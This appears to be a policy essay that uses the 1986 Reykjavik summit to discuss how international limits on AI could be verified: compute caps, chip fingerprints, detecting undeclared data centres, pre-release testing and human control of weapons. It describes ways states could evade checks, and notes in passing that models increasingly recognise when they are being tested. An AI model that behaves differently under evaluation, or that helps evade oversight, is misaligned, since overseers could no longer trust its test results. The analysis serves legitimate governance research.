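The Americans had already heard some of the ideas Akhromeyev put forward at Reykjavik. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' oral history *Edward L. Rowny*, Rowny, an adviser on the American team, recalled discussing the same ways to count cruise missiles with Soviet officials shortly before the summit.

The most difficult subject was missile defence. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty tightly limited defences against long-range missiles. In 1983 Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a much larger defence, partly in space. His administration read the treaty as permitting far more testing than Moscow thought it did.

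The two leaders talked for ten hours over two days, according to the timetable in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. They began far apart on several subjects but moved quickly on some of them.

| Subject | Gorbachev's opening offer | Reagan's first detailed reply | Position before the final session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic arms | Cut by 50%, with substantial cuts in heavy missiles | Ceilings of 1,600 missiles and bombers, and 6,000 warheads and air-launched cruise missiles | 50% cuts, with ceilings of about 1,600 and 6,000 |
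| Intermediate-range missiles | None in Europe, talks on Asia | 100 warheads each in Europe and 100 each elsewhere | None in Europe, 100 Soviet warheads in Asia and 100 American ones on American soil |
| ABM Treaty | No withdrawal for at least ten years, tests of space weapons only in laboratories | A new treaty under which both would abolish ballistic missiles and share defences | No agreement |
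| Nuclear tests | Talks on a complete ban | Better verification of two existing treaties first | No agreed wording |

The leaders agreed on verification in principle almost at once. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Reagan quoted the Russian proverb "trust but verify", and Gorbachev smiled and said he knew it. Gorbachev then offered to accept any necessary means of checking, including on-site inspection.

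The afternoon session showed the risks of negotiating orally. The National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) records that the interpreter gave the American ceiling of 6,000 as 7,500. Gorbachev objected that negotiators had discussed 7,500 in Geneva as part of a 30% cut, and Shultz corrected the figure. Gorbachev then handed over a data sheet on the two arsenals and proposed halving every category. Reagan found the idea interesting but said he did not know all the numbers and wanted experts to study it. Gorbachev replied that this was not a matter for experts.

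### The night session

Halving the two arsenals was a matter for experts, because the arsenals were unequal and would remain so after the cut. Reagan proposed that specialists meet at eight that evening, and Gorbachev agreed. Paul Nitze led the American arms team and Akhromeyev the Soviet one.

The Soviet record, *Soviet-American High Level Meeting, Reykjavik, 11-12 October 1986* (1986), shows that the officials disagreed about what their leaders had said hours earlier. Nitze thought Reagan had not accepted the proposal to halve every category. Akhromeyev said Gorbachev had not told him that, and another Soviet negotiator, Viktor Karpov, said Reagan had at least not rejected it. Later the Americans could not hand over their own proposal because someone was still typing it in another building.

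Akhromeyev's proposed rule would have left the Soviet Union with about 700 intercontinental missiles and the United States with about 510. Nitze refused to discuss unequal levels. After hours of argument, the Soviet team took a break to report to its leadership and returned offering a 50% cut to equal numbers on both sides. Nitze set aside most of his detailed sub-limits for later talks, and the two men moved towards a text with ceilings of about 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. The Soviet team could change its position quickly because the man who could change its instructions was in the same city, whereas Soviet negotiators in Geneva might have waited months for such a change.

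Nitze also listed three verification measures for intermediate-range missiles. The two sides would exchange full data before and after the cuts, watch each other destroy missiles, and monitor the remaining missiles, with on-site inspections. Akhromeyev had no objection in principle, although he thought the wording would need work.

Cruise missiles carried by ships and submarines were harder. Richard Perle of the Pentagon said that the nuclear and conventional versions used identical launchers. Nitze said the Soviet side would have to rely on American statements about how many were nuclear, and that this was not enough. Akhromeyev wanted both sides to commit to a limit and then find a way to check it, as they had done with other weapons. He added that even signing an agreement assumes some trust. Rowny told the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that the argument went on for several hours without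 a conclusion.

The teams made no progress on missile defence. Gorbachev's proposal would have barred both states from using their right to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years. Max Kampelman, an American negotiator, asked what a state that had kept the treaty should do if it found the other breaking it. The obvious response was to withdraw, which the proposal would have ruled out. Akhromeyev answered that the Soviet Union could not disarm while the United States prepared a missile defence. Georgy Arbatov, another member of the Soviet team, told Nitze that the American plan would require "an exceptional level of trust".

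### How the talks broke down over one word

On Sunday morning the leaders settled the issue of missiles in Asia, which the specialists had referred back to them. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Gorbachev agreed to cut Soviet warheads there to 100, and Reagan accepted. Gorbachev then asked when the Americans would start making concessions. He had already complained that Washington seemed to think Moscow wanted disarmament more and hoped to use this as leverage. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, sounding keen to reach a deal similarly weakens a party's bargaining position.

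Gorbachev insisted that his proposals were a package, and Reagan rejected the link between them. Before lunch, Gorbachev said the meeting could end. They had moved on to radio broadcasts and film distribution when the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, asked whether he and Shultz were to "remain unemployed". The leaders sent the ministers to look for common language and agreed to meet again at three.

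The leaders did not have written texts to compare until the final session. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that session records that an American notetaker typed the Soviet proposal from a translation that a Soviet colleague dictated. Both texts called for a 50% cut in strategic arms by the end of 1991. Over the following five years, the American text would have abolished all "offensive ballistic missiles" and the Soviet text all "strategic offensive arms". The difference mattered because the Soviet Union relied mainly on missiles, while the United States had many more bombers, which the American wording would have let it keep.

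Shultz noticed the difference, and the leaders took an hour's break to work on the texts. Reagan returned with a version that still mentioned only ballistic missiles in the second period. He said he had received a message that the Soviets mainly wanted to abolish these, and Gorbachev told him this was wrong. In the Soviet version of the conversation, the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks*, Reagan then asked whether they meant to eliminate all nuclear devices, including bombs and battlefield weapons. Gorbachev said they could list all of them, and Shultz replied, "Then let's do it."

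Within a few sentences, the leaders went from correcting a mismatch in wording to provisionally agreeing to abolish every American and Soviet nuclear weapon. Nobody in that exchange asked how an inspector would find a hidden warhead, although Nitze and Akhromeyev had spent much of the night failing to solve the far smaller problem of counting missiles on ships.

The talks then broke down over missile defence. The American text allowed research, development and testing "which is permitted by the ABM Treaty". The two governments disagreed about what the treaty permitted, so they could have signed that phrase without settling their disagreement. Gorbachev saw this and asked whether Reagan had left out "laboratory" on purpose, and Reagan confirmed that he had.

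Both men then described the trouble they would face at home. Reagan said that he had promised Americans he would not give up SDI, and that right-wing critics were already "kicking his brains out". Gorbachev said that people in Moscow would call him a fool if he let the Americans test in space. The pressure on Reagan was real. Three days before the meeting, Weinrod and Tsypkin (1986) had warned in *The Dangers of Overselling the Mini-Summit* that Gorbachev would try to extract concessions on arms control. Reagan's advisers were also divided. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter on Nitze, describes how Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger grew suspicious of Nitze for suggesting that the United States give up parts of SDI.

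Gorbachev's limits were either looser than he claimed or soon became so. Savranskaya and Blanton report that on 30 October the Politburo discussed a new position that would allow tests in the air and at ground sites, but not in space. Gorbachev had come close to this in his last minutes with Reagan, when he offered to sign "in two minutes" if they could ban testing in space, but then repeated the clause about laboratories. Nobody asked whether tests outside a laboratory but below space might be acceptable. Specialists might have found that option given another night, though Reagan would still have had to accept a ban on tests in space.

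The Soviet and American records of the summit agree closely, but their endings differ. In the Soviet version, Reagan tells Gorbachev, "I think you didn't want to achieve an agreement anyway." The American version omits this and has the two men exchange regards to Nancy Reagan. The State Department also produced a second version of its record, and an editor's note to the State Department's *Cold War* (1986) suggests officials may have worried about how others would interpret the summit.

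### Objections from generals and allies

America's generals and allies had no negotiated draft to object to before the summit, so they objected afterwards. On 3 November Reagan signed a directive on following up the summit. Savranskaya and Blanton observe that it kept the goal of eliminating ballistic missiles but omitted what Reagan and Shultz had said about abolishing all nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff soon warned that without ballistic missiles, the United States would need to spend far more on conventional forces.

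Reagan insisted on cutting Soviet missiles in Asia too, partly because allied governments in Europe and Asia had demanded a worldwide limit. But he had not consulted the allies before proposing to abolish ballistic missiles, a class that included the Trident, which Britain was buying from the United States for its own deterrent. Margaret Thatcher later wrote that she felt as if there had been an earthquake beneath her feet.

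The Press's *Soviets still hope for N-arms accord* (1986) reported that Karpov was due to meet Thatcher within days of the summit, and that President François Mitterrand would fly to London to discuss the British and French deterrents with her. In November Thatcher visited Reagan at Camp David. They announced that intermediate-range missiles, 50% cuts in strategic arms and a ban on chemical weapons should come first, and did not list abolishing ballistic missiles as a priority.

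### Camp David and Anchorage

Begin and Sadat arrived at Camp David in September 1978 without an agreed text, and Carter's team wrote one while they were there. After the two leaders had argued for three days without result, the team showed a single American draft to each delegation separately, listened to the complaints and rewrote it. By the usual count, the team went through 23 drafts in 13 days. Neither leader had to concede anything directly to the other, and each could wait to see the whole bargain before he accepted any of it.

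Begin had vowed not to give up the Israeli settlements in Sinai, so a letter accompanying the accords left the decision to the Knesset. This let him accept a result that he could not easily have conceded in person. Less than two weeks later, the Knesset approved the accords, including the removal of the settlements, by 84 votes to 19.

Even at Camp David, the leaders left one important point to conversation. Late on the twelfth night, Carter understood Begin to promise that Israel would build no new settlements in the West Bank and Gaza while talks on Palestinian autonomy continued. Begin said he had promised only a three-month freeze, and his letter committed him to nothing longer. The dispute damaged their relations and was never resolved. The delegations did write down the main terms of a treaty between Egypt and Israel, which the two countries signed in March 1979.

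Trump and President Vladimir Putin had much less time to prepare for their meeting on the war in Ukraine, held in Anchorage, Alaska, on 15 August 2025. They had announced it a week earlier. The two leaders, each with two advisers, talked for nearly three hours but dropped a planned session with larger delegations. Putin told reporters that they had reached an understanding, while Trump said "there's no deal until there's a deal", and neither took questions.

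Trump went to Alaska seeking a ceasefire, but afterwards he said the two sides should go straight to a peace agreement, as Putin preferred. His envoy Steve Witkoff said that Putin had agreed to let the United States and Europe give Ukraine a security guarantee similar to NATO's. Within days the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia had to be involved in any such guarantee. Without a joint text, outsiders couldn't tell whether Putin had withdrawn a concession, attached a condition that Witkoff left out, or never made the concession. Ukraine's president and several European leaders flew to Washington three days after the summit to find out what Trump had discussed and to influence what came next, much as Thatcher had done in 1986.

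### Two readings of Reykjavik

Critics who call Reykjavik a reckless near-miss have a strong case about the plan to abolish nuclear weapons. Reagan and Gorbachev had no estimate of how it would affect the balance of conventional forces in Europe, no way to verify it and no support from the allies it affected. If Gorbachev had accepted Reagan's wording on missile defence, Reagan would have gone home with a treaty that his own military opposed and the Senate might well have rejected. Involuntary defection on that scale could have damaged relations more than the summit's failure did. On this view, it was better that the dispute over the laboratory prevented an agreement the two men could not have kept.

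Reagan did not permanently lose the nuclear cuts he turned down at Reykjavik, though some critics at the time thought refusing was a mistake. One, in a comment reprinted in The Nation's *Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev Meet in Reykjavik, Iceland, to Negotiate Disarmament*, accused him of forfeiting the only substantial nuclear cuts in history to protect SDI. But on 22 October the State Department sent its Geneva negotiators new guidance based on the American proposals in Iceland, according to its *Telegram From the Department of State* (1986). The two governments signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, after Gorbachev had separated that issue from the rest of his package.

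On the more favourable reading, the meeting showed what each side would accept. In a few hours Gorbachev dropped his demand to count British and French weapons, agreed to inspections on Soviet soil and accepted equal ceilings. After that, Soviet negotiators could hardly argue that these terms were impossible. Yuri Nazarkin, a Soviet ambassador who took part in the later strategic arms talks, writes in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2024) that the four summits from 1985 to 1988, including this one, stopped a dangerous decline in relations.

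That reading can make the process sound more balanced than it was, because Gorbachev made most of the concessions. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the Reagan and Bush administrations used the strategic arms talks to support American military primacy. Gorbachev might have agreed in part, since he told Reagan in the last session that the Americans had not made one substantial step in his direction.

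The favourable reading is most convincing on the subjects that specialists worked on overnight. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, the numbers Nitze and Akhromeyev had discussed. It also contained the kind of sub-limits they had put off. The two governments still had no agreed way to check nuclear cruise missiles at sea, so they exchanged declarations about them outside the treaty, an idea Nitze had raised that night. The leaders' promise to abolish all nuclear weapons, improvised in the final session, was gone from American policy within a month.

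## What limits on AI could be checked, and by what means

At Reykjavik, Nitze and Akhromeyev agreed on numbers for missiles and bombers in one night, because both states had spent years counting these weapons by satellite. They could not agree on sea-launched cruise missiles, whose nuclear and conventional versions looked alike. Most limits on AI would raise the same problem, because permitted and forbidden computing look alike from outside, and a finished model fits on a few disks.

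Negotiators could still choose among limits that leave very different traces.

| Limit | Observable sign | Who could see it | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Chips, cooling plant and electricity on the scale of the run | Satellite operators, chip makers, power companies, inspectors | What the chips compute, and runs split among sites |
| Pause on large training runs | Idle chips, or chips doing only permitted work | Satellite operators and power companies for a shutdown, inspectors for the rest | Training mixed in with permitted work |
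| Tests before release | A test result and a public release | Testers with access to the model, and its users later | Private use before release, and changes after the test |
| Limits on AI-run AI research | Experiments, code and records of what AI systems did | Staff and auditors in declared laboratories | Small experiments on undeclared chips |
| Ban on a particular military use | The weapon's hardware, or its wreckage | Inspectors with access, or an enemy in battle | Software, and abilities the state has never used |
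| Human control over weapons decisions | Manuals, training and logs of approvals | Mostly the state's own officers and crews | Whether a person really decided |

### A training cap in chips and megawatts

A cap on training compute is the easiest of these limits to express in terms of physical equipment. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer could use 29,000 chips for 100 days or 10,000 chips for 289 days. If each chip and its share of the cooling and networking draw 1.4 kilowatts, the faster run needs about 40 megawatts and the slower one about 14 megawatts.

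Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight sets of proposals for checking AI agreements. Four named a strict cap, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The highest cap is 1,000 times the lowest, so an inspector would be checking for very different amounts of computation.

| Cap (operations) | Chip-days | Chips for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29,000 | 290 | 0.4 MW |
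| 10²⁵ | 290,000 | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 2.9 million | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 14.5 million | 145,000 | 200 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 29 million | 290,000 | 405 MW |

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations needs as much electricity as a small city, while one of 10²⁴ would fit in an ordinary commercial building. A stricter cap on computation is therefore harder to check, which is a problem for people who want a strict cap because they think AI is dangerous.

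### Records of what the chips have done

A power reading of 40 megawatts shows the size of an operation but not its purpose. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for inspectors to find out what the operation's chips have been used for.

A model consists of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step. In Shavit's design, each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, containing the data, the settings and periodic copies of the weights. Inspectors pick chips at random, read their fingerprints and ask for the transcript that explains each one. They can then repeat a short stretch of the training to check that one saved copy leads to the next. If the developer has no transcript to match a fingerprint, the inspectors have found an undeclared run. Shavit also wanted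 governments to track chips from the factory, so that a developer couldn't keep some of them out of the random selection.

With random sampling, inspectors would need to check only a small fraction of a company's chips. If a company owns 100,000 chips and used 29,000 of them for a forbidden run, nine chips chosen at random will include at least one of the 29,000 with probability 1 − 0.71⁹, or about 95%. If only one in a hundred of the participating chips had saved a usable fingerprint, inspectors would need to sample about 1,030 chips, or about 1% of the total, for the same chance of finding one.

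Making the fingerprints trustworthy is harder, because the chips belong to the party under inspection, which may have a government's hackers to help it tamper with them. Shavit acknowledged that many chips already on the market lacked the security features his design needs, and he presented the design as a set of problems still to be solved. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, adds that leading chips may not give exactly the same result when they repeat a calculation. Inspectors would have to decide how large a discrepancy they could attribute to noise.

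Shavit's inspectors rule out a forbidden training run by accounting for everything else the chips did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) builds its whole framework on such compute accounting. Inspectors estimate how much work a site could have done, perhaps from power readings, and subtract the work that the developer has declared and they have checked. A site with 300,000 chips has about 110 million chip-days a year, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would use 2.6% of them, so an estimate with a 3% error could miss it. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would use 13% and be much harder to miss.

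### Telling training from other work

A pause on large training runs is simple to check if the owners switch their chips off, because the heat and electricity demand disappear. But the same chips also run finished models for customers (inference), which few governments would want to stop. If the chips stayed on, inspectors would have to show that they were serving customers and not training anything large. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) treats this as a separate problem from finding the chips.

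Inspectors could try to identify the type of work chips are doing from side effects, such as patterns in power use or in traffic between chips. Workload classification, as this is called, is still at the laboratory stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a 2026 paper, uses measurements of the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip during training, inference and unrelated work. The measurements include training hidden inside declared inference, the kind of evasion that matters most for a pause. A method that works on one chip in a laboratory would still have to work across a hall of 100,000 chips whose owner wants to prevent detection.

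The distinction between training and inference is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt many problems and adjust its weights according to which attempts succeed. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which is inference. A rule against training would need to cover reinforcement learning, but a classifier that detects ordinary training by its steady rhythm might miss it.

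*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all data passing between a data centre and the outside world, instead of monitoring each chip. States could also limit the connections between groups of chips, which would make large training runs impractical because training usually needs much faster links than inference. Harack and colleagues cite Scher and Thiergart's estimate that this could make a forbidden run about a hundred times as expensive. Inspectors could check the cabling without learning much about what the chips compute, but the restriction would also slow some permitted work.

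*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates site inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. It also cites a framework by Miles Brundage and colleagues with four levels of assurance. The highest includes destructive tests on samples of hardware and monitoring for active deception. Brundage and his colleagues judge such levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

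Remote inspections may be easier to arrange. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspections as relatively established, including walkthroughs in which an auditor directs the person holding the camera. The United States could use these inspections to enforce its export rules and learn whether they would suit a wider agreement. They can show that chips are where the owner says they are, but not what the chips are computing.

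### Finding chips that nobody has declared

All these checks apply only to chips the inspectors know about, and a government that wanted to cheat would probably use other chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) groups ten methods by the cooperation they require. National technical means require none, inspections require the other side's permission, and using the chips themselves as monitors requires agreements about advanced hardware.

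Cooling equipment is the clearest sign of a data centre seen from above. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100 draw about 10 megawatts and fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. A row of cooling towers is unusual beside such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a twelve-metre container. The evidence for a detection limit near 10 megawatts comes from one open-source classifier of satellite images, which recognised every larger site in its test and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

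Electricity records help in a similar way, because a data centre draws nearly the same power at night as by day. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw power this steadily, and a foreign government usually can't read the records unless the power company cooperates.

Production and sales records can be used to track chips from the factory onward. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a small number of plants could therefore count new AI chips as they leave. A server at a known location could later check a chip's rough location by timing its reply to a signal. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would mean the chip was no more than 1,000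 kilometres away, provided that nobody had copied the secret key that identifies it.

Chips already in use are a bigger problem than new ones. When Shavit wrote in 2023, developers and other buyers had hundreds of thousands of them. Koopmanschap and Barten use a later count of 20.2 million. Researchers using public information had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but an effort to locate the largest sites had placed only 15% in particular buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. A million chips working together could reach 10²⁶ operations in three days, and 10,000 could do it in 289 days.

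They conclude that outsiders can mostly find sites with 10,000 chips or more if nobody is hiding them. They can't rule out an actively concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the upper end would be difficult to hide. The 29,000 chips in the example fall inside that range. Inspectors with a right to visit suspicious sites at short notice would narrow the range, but such rights can go unused. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

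### Tests before release

Requiring developers to test models before release would interfere less with their work than a cap. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that combines the two ideas. Above a compute threshold, developers would have to submit their models, information security and governance to audits overseen by a network of national AI safety institutes.

The release of a public model is easy to see, and a tester with access can record its test results. Inspectors would also need to know that the tested model is the one customers receive, because a developer might submit a cautious version for testing and release another, or retrain the model afterwards. Inspectors could establish this with a fingerprint of the weights if they could also confirm which weights the company's chips had loaded.

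Testing the right model can still give a misleading result. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and that a test score can justify further investigation but can't settle what a model can do. A rule that applies only at release also misses models that a state never releases. An intelligence agency could use such a model for cyberattacks for years without triggering the rule. Baker and colleagues make a similar objection to checking only public products, since outsiders would not see private uses. To cover private uses, the rule would have to require tests before any large-scale use, and inspectors would again need to know what the chips were doing.

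### AI systems that do AI research

Some proposals would limit research as well as training, because better methods can make AI more capable without exceeding a cap on compute. The most urgent limits concern AI research done by AI systems, which leading developers are trying to make possible.

Scher lists 28 possible ways to support or check such limits. In declared laboratories, auditors could work on site, and software could scan code, experiment logs and the output of AI systems for forbidden research. Undeclared laboratories are much harder to check because research can start very small. Scher cites an analysis which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100-class chips for about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size in the world.

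Secret research is less useful if a state cannot apply it at scale. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need big clusters to learn which are worth keeping. Scher therefore suggests that inspectors review the code for training runs on large declared clusters and look for undisclosed methods. A state could still use its discoveries in a secret data centre, but the centre would have to be large enough to risk exposure.

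Whistleblowers and interviews need no new technology. The American securities regulator pays informants between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects, and Scher reports that it has paid over $2 billion since 2010. A similar scheme for AI could also offer asylum to informants and their families. People are poor at detecting lies from behaviour, so interviewers would learn more by comparing several employees' accounts with each other and with documents.

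Whistleblowing works better when more people know the secret. Suppose each person has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently. The chance of at least one report that year is about 92% if 500 people know, but under 10% if only 20 do. If AI systems take over most of the research, a secret project may need only a small staff, and whistleblowing, the method most ready for use now, would lose much of its value. Automated monitoring could make up for some of that loss, since closely watching an AI system raises fewer legal objections than watching a person, but it would work only on chips that inspectors can reach.

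### How a fixed cap loses its effect

Better software could quickly weaken a compute cap. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. If that continued, a developer two years from now could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations. That would take 3,600 chips running for 100 days and drawing 5 megawatts, too small a site for satellites to detect reliably. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. At that rate, 1,800 chips and 2.5 megawatts would be enough.

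A state under a cap might not gain this much. Scher cites 2025 research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that several of the most important innovations had different benefits at small and large scales, so a developer limited to small runs may get less from them than the overall trend suggests. Legal restrictions on research would also slow progress. Scher guesses that they would reduce research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he acknowledges that this is speculative.

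Distributed training also weakens the cap, by making runs harder to detect rather than smaller. Chips in a training run normally exchange results so often that they need to be close together. In January 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported a method that needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth for models with billions of parameters. That May, the company Prime Intellect released a 32-billion-parameter model after running its reinforcement learning on computers spread around the world. Both projects were far smaller than frontier training, but Harack and colleagues assume, as a precaution, that large distributed runs will become practical with little loss of efficiency. If so, 29 sites with 1,000 chips each could complete the 10²⁶-operation run in 100 days, with each site drawing only 1.4 megawatts. If splitting the work wasted a fifth of the computing, the run would need 36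 sites.

Developers can also improve a model after its initial training. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had turned its V3 model into the reasoning model R1 with about 147,000 chip-hours, compared with 2.8 million for V3. When xAI presented Grok 4 that July, it indicated that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for initial training. A cap that counted only initial training would have missed about 5% of the compute in DeepSeek's case and about half in xAI's.

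Negotiators could count later training towards the cap or limit it separately. The strictest proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison allows 10²³ operations after initial training, which 29 chips could perform in 100 days. Satellites would not detect so few chips. Training caps also don't limit how much compute a user uses to run the finished model. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on a set of reasoning puzzles, and 88% with 172 times as much compute.

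The parties could respond by lowering the cap every year or two. Each reduction would bring smaller sites under the rule, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden facilities to be the first part of enforcement to fail. A permanent cap would be easy for leaders to announce but would soon restrain very little.

### Military uses and human control

Measuring compute is a poor way to detect military AI. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could restrict specialised military models by forbidding the use of weapons data in training, but add that small models may be enough for narrow tasks. A model that steers a drone towards a vehicle doesn't need 29,000 chips, so inspectors would have to examine the weapon itself.

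Some bans could be checked by examining hardware. If states banned drones that attack without any radio link to an operator, an inspector could look for a receiver, and an enemy could look for one in the wreckage. Harack and colleagues consider two related proofs, in which a state opens a weapon's design to show either that the AI has no connection to the trigger or that the onboard processor is too weak for full autonomy. They think both are technically possible, but armies may refuse because nearly any detail of a weapon can help a rival defeat it.

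Human control is harder to check than any of these bans, because the same weapon can operate with or without it. A drone might show its operator a target and wait for her to press a key. A software change could make it attack unless she objects within five seconds, or attack without consulting her at all. The airframe, radio and warhead would be identical in all three versions, so an inspector who confirmed the first version one day could not tell whether the drone was still running it the next.

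Human control over an autonomous weapon depends partly on the training and procedures of the people who use it. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) examines an American military directive that requires designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of force. If a weapon can't complete an engagement in the time its commander intended, it must stop or seek more input from an operator. The directive also relies on legal review, testing, training and doctrine. An inspector could read the manual but would struggle to establish whether crews follow it in combat.

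A state could try to prove that the AI aboard a weapon can't fire it. But the weapon would pass inspection even if an automated system elsewhere could send the firing order without a person deciding to fire. A state that cheated this way would still be at a disadvantage, because its weapon would depend on communications that an enemy could jam.

Inspectors could instead approve a particular model and check that every weapon carries it. Harack and colleagues think this would require hardware that does not appear to exist yet and might take several years to develop. Some versions would also prevent software updates, which armies use constantly.

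Logs need less new technology. A weapon could record what it detected and who approved the attack, and the state could immediately send the other side a cryptographic fingerprint of the record. If the state revealed the record years later, the other side could use the fingerprint to check that it had not been altered. Weapons on long missions might produce more data than they can store, and inspectors would need to know that the log came from the weapon and had not been fabricated at headquarters. Even a genuine log proves only that someone pressed a key, so logging could deter a state from abandoning human control entirely but would provide little evidence about the quality of the decision.

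Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. Leaders can state such a rule in one sentence even though specialists may be unable to check compliance after years of work. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen concerns this kind of rule.

### How soon the checks could be ready

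Baker and colleagues group the means of verification into six layers, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others. Three use technology: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Governments could start using these three with relatively little preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain. Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identify, but warn that states could probably evade the technological layers until researchers make substantial progress.

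| Task | Optimistic estimate | Sceptical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Check computing in declared data centres | Harack and colleagues: possible after five years of serious effort | Baker and colleagues: technical checks are probably open to evasion until research advances |
| Find undeclared data centres | Koopmanschap and Barten: mostly possible above 10,000 chips without concealment | Koopmanschap and Barten: concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips remain possible |
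| Inspect known sites | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*: feasible now | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*: too laborious for continuous checking |
| Check limits on AI research | Scher: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence are straightforward to begin | Scher: no known method finds all the small clusters researchers could use |
| Check rules on AI weapons | Harack and colleagues: limited verification after five years | Harack and colleagues: very limited verification now |

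People who are optimistic about checking limits on AI often have doubts about it too. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. Koopmanschap and Barten's organisation, the Existential Risk Observatory, campaigns on the dangers of AI. An easily checked agreement would help their cause, so their doubts deserve some extra weight.

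*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) offers the most hopeful comparison. It argues that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI development on thousands of specialised chips would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors managed. This preparation would include secure ways to inspect hardware and a partial verification system that governments could expand quickly in a crisis. However, nuclear inspectors had decades to improve their methods and, unlike the uranium needed for a bomb, the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability falls every eight months.

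A compute cap would also become less effective over five years. If the computing needed to match a given model kept halving every eight months, a developer could by then match a 10²⁶-operation model with 160 chips running for 100 days. Inspectors who were finally able to check large data centres could miss a model of that ability, because training it would no longer require such a site. They could still catch an attempt to train the most capable model of the day, as long as frontier training continued to need enormous sites. A cap can therefore do more to stop a rival from racing ahead than to deny it a particular dangerous ability, and two leaders may agree on a number without agreeing which of these they want.

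## When inspection reveals too much to the rival

An inspector who wants to confirm that 30,000 chips aren't training a forbidden model may have to see what they are doing instead. He could learn how a company builds its best models, what the intelligence services use them for, or where the data centre is easiest to sabotage. A government may therefore refuse inspections even if it intends to keep the agreement.

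The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off and argue that it is the main obstacle to arms control. Arms races are expensive for both sides, and the usual explanation for them is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, because a state can prove its compliance by opening enough of its territory to the other side, and good enough monitoring would remove the need for trust. They therefore ask why states so seldom allow such monitoring.

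### Too little monitoring and too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm and another might monitor it. A deal requires monitoring that makes discovery likely enough to deter cheating. But the monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting the information, in a war or an arms race, than by keeping the deal. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow, no deal is possible, even though both states would prefer restraint.

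If monitoring were perfect and gave the rival nothing to exploit, states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. A state would discover cheating at once and respond just as it would have done without a deal, so signing would not weaken it, and both sides would save the cost of arming. But states face a commitment problem, because the monitoring state can't bind itself to ignore what its inspectors learn.

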